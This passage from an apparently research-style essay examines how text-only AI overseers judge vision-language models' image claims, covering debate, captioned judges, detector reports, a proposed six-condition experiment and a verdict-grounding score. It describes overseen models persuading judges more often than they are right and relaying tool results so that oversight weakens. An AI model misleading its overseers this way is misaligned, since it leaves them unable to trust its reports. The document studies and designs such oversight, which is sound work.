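| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description, and 4.2 times as many with the list. Their flags were also at least as accurate. Excluding opinions, 78% were correct with a single description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged description and summary.

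The 4.9 figure still overstates how much better participants became at catching errors, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. Chen and colleagues counted the claims that participants flagged, not the share of false claims they caught, so the experiment doesn't show how many false claims they missed.

Disagreement between descriptions gave participants a better reason for doubt. With a single description, they mostly flagged claims for lacking detail or sounding tentative, much as Huh and colleagues' blind raters took detail and confidence as signs of accuracy. One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors in the study. With several descriptions, participants based about 95% of their flags on inconsistencies.

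Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some display of disagreement to a single description. Eleven ranked the summary first, and nine ranked the merged description second. Two liked the list best, but the other 13 found it too much to process, because a screen reader reads the descriptions one after another and the listener has to remember them all.

Participants were more divided about how to show support for each version. Five preferred a count for each model, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator, and two preferred phrases such as "moderately supported". Percentages are easy to misread, since "marble (56%)" means only that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble.

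### Agreement, silence and misplaced doubt

If all three models make the same error, the summary lists it as a point of agreement. One participant felt "pretty secure" about what the models agreed on, but models from different companies often share mistakes. The nine descriptions also provide much less evidence than nine independent observers would, because each model wrote three of them. When the image contains a barcode or text, a barcode scanner or text reader would be better at exposing a shared error.

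People may also come to trust true claims less. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a crowded map because only some of the models had mentioned the country. The other models may have described different details. An overseer should distinguish a contradiction from an omission, and can resolve an omission by asking the other models directly about the detail they left out, in this case Romania.

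The drop in perceived reliability from 5.78 to 3.93 was probably reasonable for these images, since Chen and colleagues chose them to provoke errors and disagreement. Ratings of whole descriptions can't show whether trust fell more for false claims than for true ones. The experiment also didn't include easy images to test whether people would keep trusting accurate descriptions.

### What a text-only model can take over

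Text-only models can't pick up a can or dial an extension, and they can't move the camera unless a developer gives them control of it. But touch helps people only with things within reach. A blind safety officer who receives a photograph from a distant warehouse can't feel whether there is a third worker by the forklift. Both the officer and a text-only model would benefit from evidence independent of the photograph, such as a door-badge log showing how many people had entered, and from a way to request a new picture.

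Sighted people can also offer information without being asked. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) compares two episodes in which the same blind woman searched for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent and then with a sighted volunteer on the phone. The volunteer took the initiative in response to what appeared on the video, but the agent did not. Two episodes can't show how often this happens, but they illustrate how an overseer can miss information when a tool only answers questions.

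In *Beyond Being Accurate*, ten blind and low-vision people made clay copies of 3D models, guided by sighted researchers who played an AI, reading from prepared scripts. The descriptions gave participants a general impression of the 3D models but not enough to specify changes, because that depended on features they hadn't known to ask about. A text-only model may also not know which features to ask about, which is another reason to ask for a general inventory of the image.

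Comparing many descriptions should be easier for a language model than for someone using a screen reader. The model can process all nine in full, so it wouldn't need another model's summary, which might drop claims or merge them wrongly. But Chen and colleagues tested people, so their results don't show that a text-only model would catch more errors this way.

The habit of asking for help when the stakes are high is also worth copying. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* said that if the AI behaved oddly with a document or money, they would give up on it and call a human volunteer. A text-only model needs an explicit rule for which claims are serious enough to need help and whom to ask.

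## Testing whether tools improve the decisions of overseers who cannot see

A detector can be accurate without improving the decisions of the overseer who receives its reports. The overseer may ignore the reports, misread them or trust them too much. To measure the benefit, an experimenter has to compare the same overseer's decisions with and without the tools. The natural baseline is how well text-only judges decide when they have only other models' words to rely on.

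### Debate before a judge who cannot see

Adhikari and Lapata measured something close to that baseline. Their experts were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and their judge was a text-only model with 32 billion. The questions tested general perception, visual mathematics and college-level subjects. The judge ruled only on questions where two experts disagreed. In a debate, each expert defended its own answer for two rounds. In a consultation, a single expert argued for its answer while the judge asked probing questions.

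| Expert | Expert's own accuracy on disputed questions | Judge with one adviser | Judge after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

When two experts disagree, at most one of them is right. If all pairings count equally, a judge who tossed a coin between the two answers would be right about 42% of the time, and a judge who always recognised a correct answer would be right about 84% of the time. With debate, the judge was right about 59% of the time, a real gain over guessing. An overseer who already knew that Qwen was the best expert would gain much less, because always siding with Qwen in its disputes gives 55.0%, and debate adds 5.5 points to that. Results were worse when one expert was far more accurate than the other.

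When each expert was the judge's only adviser, three of the four persuaded the judge much more often than they were right. In debates, an expert's share of wins roughly matched its accuracy.

The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and each debater's detailed description of the image. It was instructed to check each debater's arguments against that debater's own description, which can expose a contradiction but not an invention that the debater repeats consistently. It was also instructed to give credit for detail and for agreement with common sense, and a plausible invention has both. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge. When both experts make the same mistake, no debate starts because they have nothing to dispute.

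The main results include no score for the judge answering from the question alone, so some of its 59% may come from guessing well. Its verdicts still seem to contain useful information. When the researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision on the judge's reasoning from debates, the model's average accuracy on benchmarks not used in that training rose from 63.2% to 67.5%.

Experiments with text suggest what a judge needs to benefit from debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding an independent critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In one case, the critic gave an example of an impossible input that a program accepted. The judge worked through the example, found that the critic was right and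 changed its verdict.

The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was little or no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges in those pairings also tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. In one pairing, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 31% when it had one. Longer debates added almost nothing, as verdicts based on the critic's first message alone matched those from full debates 94–99% of the time.

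If one model reports two people in a photograph of a warehouse and a critic reports a third beside the forklift, a judge who can't see has no way to check either statement without tools. With tools, the judge could run a region query at the spot the critic named. One objection and one query might take less work and be more informative than a long debate, although Elasky and colleagues tested only judges who had access to the whole problem.

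### Judges with a written account of the image

Developers have also given text-only judges written descriptions of images. In 2023, LLaVA's developers gave GPT-4 captions and object bounding boxes so that it could grade answers about images. A much newer study appears to show that captions help a lot, but its two main judges differed in several ways besides captions.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline a question when the image was blank or the wrong one. They used two judges, one with captions and one without, to count mirages, which here are answers that treat a blank or wrong image as if it supported them. For the untrained models, the judge without captions counted mirages in 70–98% of these cases, and the judge with captions in 45–88%.

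| | Judge without captions | Judge with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.5 |
| Receives the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Receives the question | No | Yes |
| Receives a caption of the image | No | Yes |
| Knows whether the image was blank or wrong | No | Yes |
| Task | Decide whether the answer expresses doubt about a missing image | Answer four yes-or-no questions about the answer |

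The difference in mirage rates doesn't measure how much captions help, because the judge with captions was also a newer model with a better set of questions, and it was told whether each image was valid, which was the most important fact about each case.

People then labelled 420 answers without knowing either judge's verdict. Ahmed and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini with the captions and the other extra information, so this comparison holds the model constant. Agreement in the table is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column, unlike the main analysis, counts garbled answers as mirages.

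| Judge | Mirage rate (people: 25%) | Agreement with people | Agreement if garbled answers count as mirages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without captions | 49% | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini with captions | 29% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 with captions | 39% | 0.63 | 0.84 |

By the main count, the extra information greatly improved GPT-4o-mini's judgements. Nearly all of the improvement came from cases with wrong images. For blank images, its agreement with people was already 0.84 without captions. But the improvement disappears if garbled answers count as mirages.

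The instructions for the judge without captions were also poorly chosen. They asked about missing images, so the judge often gave no credit to answers that correctly said the image was unrelated to the question. When the untrained models were shown wrong images, it labelled 305 of their 447 such answers as mirages. Better instructions would have fixed many of these errors without giving the judge any information about the image.

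Captions worked well as substitutes for images in this task. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the images instead of the captions, it returned the same verdict in 97.9% of 12,000 cases. However, the captions were at most 12 words long and named the kind of image and its main subject. A caption such as "warehouse interior with forklift" is enough to reveal that an answer about a chest X-ray doesn't match the image, but it doesn't show how many people are there. For more than half of the captions, the captioning model had also received other questions about the same image with their correct answers, which an ordinary perception tool wouldn't have.

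### Detector reports for a model that has to answer

A robotics experiment gives better evidence that a text-only model can use detailed tool reports. In *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder*, Xu and Sankar (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about photographs taken by a robot on a university campus. The questions covered counts, directions, distances and objects in the robot's path. Each question had three options, so random guessing would get about 33% right.

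| What the model receives | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| The question and detector reports, as text | 76.7% | 78.9% |
| The question and the photograph (vision-language model) | 69.1% | 74.6% |

The detector reports nearly doubled the text-only model's accuracy, making it more accurate than a vision-language model of the same size. On a different set of questions, accuracy was 95.5% with human annotations instead of detector reports, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the detectors.

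The conditions favoured the tools. The researchers had trained the detectors on recordings from the same campus, and an ordinary program converted the detections into text that used the exact wording of the answer options, such as "under 5 m" for a distance. After training on the task, the text-only model and the vision-language model scored almost the same, at 84.0% and 84.4%.

The wording of the reports mattered a great deal. When Xu and Sankar presented the same human annotations as a prose caption, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 80.4%. The text-only models handled detector errors fairly well but were bad at arithmetic, so the program calculated distance bands and counts in advance. It also marked uncertain detections and distances close to a boundary between bands. A text-only overseer would probably benefit from the same treatment, such as a line giving the number of people above the cut-off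 and the number just below it.

Answering a question is still a different task from judging another model's claims. The text-only model did not have to weigh the detector reports against another model's confident description. An overseer does, and may believe the description over the reports.

Even a perfect report may not be enough to correct a model that has other reasons for its belief. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses pictures of objects with an essential part missing, which vision-language models often report as visible. The experimenters gave ten recent models the output of a simulated perfect detector. Scores rose by an average of about 9 points when the report came before the model's first answer and 8 points when it came afterwards, but 18 of the 20 scores were still below 75%. Unlike these models, a text-only overseer has no picture to distract it, but it still has expectations,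 such as that a bicycle has two wheels.

### The missing experiment

A brief search in October 2026 found no experiment that measured how much separate tools improve a text-only judge's decisions about another model's claims about images, compared with relying on that model's words alone. Some studies come close. Woodpecker gave tool reports to a text-only model, but compared the results with the uncorrected answers, not with the decisions of a text-only judge without tools. For audio, TRACE compared a judge's choices with and without extra tool reports, but the task was to pick the better of two spoken replies.

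*Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) presents the nearest case for images, a benchmark in which each task combines an image containing text, a user's statement and a question. In 1,600 of the 1,800 tasks, the researchers introduced a fault, such as a statement that contradicts a number in the image or a question about blurred text. A good system should notice the fault and decline to answer. Two of the 17 systems tested were text-only models that received the output of an OCR program, PP-OCRv5, instead of the image.

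This set-up checks a user's statement rather than a model's, but the problem is much the same. It can't measure how much the tool helps, because the researchers didn't run the text-only models without the OCR output. The test may also favour these systems, since the researchers built the tasks from facts extracted with PP-OCRv5. People checked every task and corrected some, but text that PP-OCRv5 reads badly may still be rarer in the benchmark than in everyday photographs.

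Zhou and colleagues also found that instructions can matter more than most differences between systems. GPT-5, which received the images, detected 15.4% of the faulty tasks when its instructions didn't mention checking, and 84.4% when they did. The instruction to check also made many models refuse tasks without faults more often. An experiment that gave this instruction only to overseers with tools therefore couldn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the instruction.

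### Six conditions for the same claims

The missing experiment could work as follows. An overseen model describes several hundred new photographs, a language model splits the descriptions into claims, and people label each claim as true, false or ambiguous. The photographs need to be new because a text-only overseer may remember captions of published ones. The overseer then judges the same claims under six conditions, starting afresh each time with no memory of its earlier verdicts.

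| Condition | What the overseer receives |
|---|---|
| Words only | The overseen model's description |
| Own tools | The description, and reports from tools that the overseer queries on the original file |
| Relayed tools | The description, and the overseen model's account of what the same tools reported |
| Shared encoder | The same as "own tools", but with a detector that uses the overseen model's visual encoder |
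| Shuffled reports | The description, and tool reports about a different photograph |
| True annotations | The description, and human annotations laid out like tool reports |

The benefit of the tools is the difference in results between the "own tools" and "words only" conditions. Every condition must use the same descriptions and the same instruction to check claims.

The relayed condition tests how much accuracy the overseer loses when the overseen model chooses the queries and reports the results. In an intermediate version, the model would choose the queries, but the tools' raw reports would go straight to the overseer. If accuracy falls only when the model also reports the results, the problem is its reporting rather than its choice of queries.

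A detector that shares an encoder with the overseen model should repeat more of that model's mistakes than a detector with a separate encoder. To isolate this effect, experimenters need to match the two detectors' accuracy on ordinary test objects, which they can do approximately by adjusting the detectors' cut-offs. Any remaining difference on the overseen model's own false claims would then come mainly from shared errors. Without this matching, the difference might arise only because one detector is better than the other.

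Shuffled reports test whether the content of the reports matters. A page of boxes and scores may make an overseer more cautious whatever it contains, and caution alone can lead the overseer to accept fewer false claims. The substitute report should come from a similar photograph, such as one of another warehouse. Ahmed and colleagues found that a wrong image from the same field was the hardest kind for their trained models to recognise. If shuffled reports help as much as real ones, the tools' findings contribute nothing to the improvement.

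Removing the reports wouldn't adequately replace this condition. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, compared the effects of blank and mismatched images on judges that can see. Four commercial models changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was the wrong image. A judge can thus react more strongly to the absence of evidence than to what the evidence contains.

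True annotations show how well the overseer could do if the tools made no mistakes. They need the same layout as the tool reports, because Xu and Sankar found a 15-point difference between two ways of writing the same facts. The annotations should also cover only what the tools could have reported. If they record that a worker is lifting a crate, and no tool in the experiment can recognise lifting, the overseer will score higher than perfect versions of those tools would allow.

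The same design would work with blind participants, but each person should judge a given claim only once, because people remember photographs and claims. The design would use recordings instead of photographs for deaf participants or text-only judges of audio.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Two error rates matter most. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the overseer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. A third figure summarises how much of the possible improvement the tools deliver:

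$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{A_{\text{tools}}-A_{\text{words}}}{A_{\text{truth}}-A_{\text{words}}}$$

Here $A$ is the overseer's accuracy, measured with its own tools, with the model's words only, and with true annotations. If accuracy is 60% with the model's words only, 72% with tools, and 90% with true annotations, the tools close 12 of the 30 points, or 40% of the gap. By the same formula, the detector reports in Xu and Sankar's experiment closed about 70% of the gap for the larger model, but this is approximate because accuracy with true annotations was measured on different questions.

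Accuracy depends on the mix of claims, so the same tools can seem helpful in one test and harmful in another. The table uses invented error rates that give the 60%, 72% and 90% in the example.

| Condition | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Accuracy if 50% of claims are true | Accuracy if 90% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 65% | 15% | 60% | 80.0% |
| Own tools | 36% | 20% | 72% | 78.4% |
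| True annotations | 12% | 8% | 90% | 91.6% |

The overseer makes the same kinds of decision in both accuracy columns, but when 90% of the claims are true, the tools appear to lower its accuracy slightly. Out of 1,000 such claims, the tools prevent 29 false acceptances and cause 45 false rejections. They are still worth using if accepting a false claim is more than about 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a true one, as it surely is when the claim is that nobody is near the forklift. Experimenters should therefore publish both error rates, so that readers can work out the result for their own mix of true and false claims and their own judgment of how bad each error is.

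Experimenters also need to count "cannot be checked" answers separately. An overseer who always gave that answer would make no false acceptances or false rejections, but would be useless. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained the same model twice with different random seeds. The first version produced mirages in 13.5% of cases and declined to answer 6.2% of questions about valid images. The second produced mirages in only 2.9% of cases, but declined to answer 44.3% of questions about valid images.

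The choice of photographs can determine the experiment's result, so the claims about them need to be ones that an overseer can't settle from general knowledge. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues had five models answer questions in ten fields with and without images. Having the image raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points for scanned documents but by only 1 point for a set of expert medical questions. If the image adds only 1 point, there is almost no gap for tools to close, and the measured share of the gap closed could be 300% or −200% by chance.

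The experiment also needs enough claims. If adding tools changes whether the overseer is right on a quarter of them, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement in accuracy, the experimenters need about 780 claims, preferably each from a different photograph.

### Whether the verdict follows the evidence

An overseer might improve for reasons unrelated to the tools' reports, or fail to improve because it doesn't use them. Shuffling the reports helps detect both problems on average. Khanbayov and Kurban tested vision-language judges more directly by changing the evidence in individual cases.

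Their test starts with an image and a piece of reasoning that contains one false visual claim, for instance that a bar in a chart stands at 40 when it stands at 30. The experimenters edit the image so that the bar does stand at 40 and leave the text exactly as it was. The claim is now true, so a judge that uses the image should change its verdict. As a control, they also make a harmless change that leaves the content alone, such as saving the image again in another encoding. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

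$$\mathrm{VGS}=P(\text{verdict changes after a truth-changing edit})-P(\text{verdict changes after a harmless edit})$$

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1. A judge that read every image perfectly but always gave the opposite verdict would also score 1, because the score measures only whether a judge uses the image.

Khanbayov and Kurban show that a judge can use the original image properly and still get a low score because it fails to notice the edit, so a low score doesn't prove that the judge ignores the image. They therefore add a second test that uses only the unedited image. The judge scores a correct piece of reasoning and a version with one false visual claim, and the detection rate is how often it gives the correct version the higher score. A judge that can't see the difference should do this at most half the time.

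Under some simplifying assumptions, the detection rate equals the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, $\pi_1$. The rate at which verdicts change after a truth-changing edit equals the share of edited images that it reads correctly, $\pi_2$. If $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is the rate of changes after harmless edits, then

$$\text{detection rate}-\mathrm{VGS}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)+\Delta_{\text{null}}$$

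Suppose a judge reads 85% of original images and 60% of edited ones correctly, and changes its verdict after 5% of harmless edits. Its detection rate is 0.85, but its VGS is only 0.55. Of the 0.30 difference, 0.25 comes from its lower accuracy on edited images and 0.05 from the verdicts it changes after harmless edits.

Across nine judges and four datasets, the VGS was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of 36 results. On the two larger datasets, a typical judge acted on only about half of the edits whose subject it could otherwise read. In six results, an auditor who dismissed any judge with a VGS below 0.20 would have dismissed one with a detection rate above 50%. Llama-3.2-Vision had the most extreme result, with a VGS of 0 and a detection rate of 100% on 22 science questions.

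The warning against misreading these low scores is more certain than the explanation for them. On the science questions, a judge's underlying score sometimes changed without crossing the cut-off for a favourable verdict, so Llama may have detected edits that did not change its verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban also expected larger edits to change more verdicts, but three of the four judges they tested showed no such pattern. In some small samples, judges without the image had detection rates as high as 64%, so a rate slightly above 50% is weak evidence that a judge is using the image.

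### Editing the tool reports

Khanbayov and Kurban tested the method only on judges that could see, so applying it to an overseer who reads tool reports is a proposal. The experimenter would keep the overseen model's description fixed and edit the reports. For the claim "there are two people", a decisive edit would add a third box labelled "person", with a detection score of 0.81, and change any line that gives the total. A harmless edit would reorder the lines or move a box by two pixels. The overseer's score would again be the rate of changed verdicts after decisive edits minus the rate after harmless ones.

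A low score could be misleading here too, because the overseer may miss one changed line in a long report. The experiment therefore needs a detection test in which the overseer receives an unedited report and rates a true claim and a false one. If the overseer reliably rates the true claim higher, it is using the reports, even if its verdicts seldom follow the edits.

Unlike editing an image, editing a tool's report changes the evidence without changing whether the claim is true, so an overseer is sometimes right to keep its verdict. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a claim had a 98.7% chance of being true if the detector found the object and a 60% chance if it didn't. An overseer who accepts anything more likely true than false would accept the claim in both cases and score 0, even though it had used the reports perfectly. Asking the overseer for a probability as well as a verdict solves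 this, since the probability should fall by about 39 points when the report changes from "found" to "not found". A fall of 5 points would suggest that the overseer was giving the detector too little weight, and a fall of 90 points that it was giving it far too much.

The experimenter can also edit the photograph and run the tools again, which tests the tools and the overseer together. Suppose adding a third worker to 100 photographs changes the tool reports for 80 of them, and the overseer changes its verdict for 60 of those 80. The edits changed 60% of the verdicts, but the overseer responded to 75% of the changes that the tools reported. A better detector might fix the 20 cases where the reports didn't change, and clearer reports or a better overseer might fix the 20 where the reports changed but the verdict didn't.

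People should check such edits before the experiment starts. Khanbayov and Kurban required at least 95% of the edits in a dataset to be valid, and they dropped one dataset that reached only 70% after seven rounds of corrections. Harmless edits to photographs, such as repainting a patch of empty wall, should use the same software as the decisive ones. Otherwise, a detector might react to traces of the editing, and the experimenter would think it had detected a third worker.
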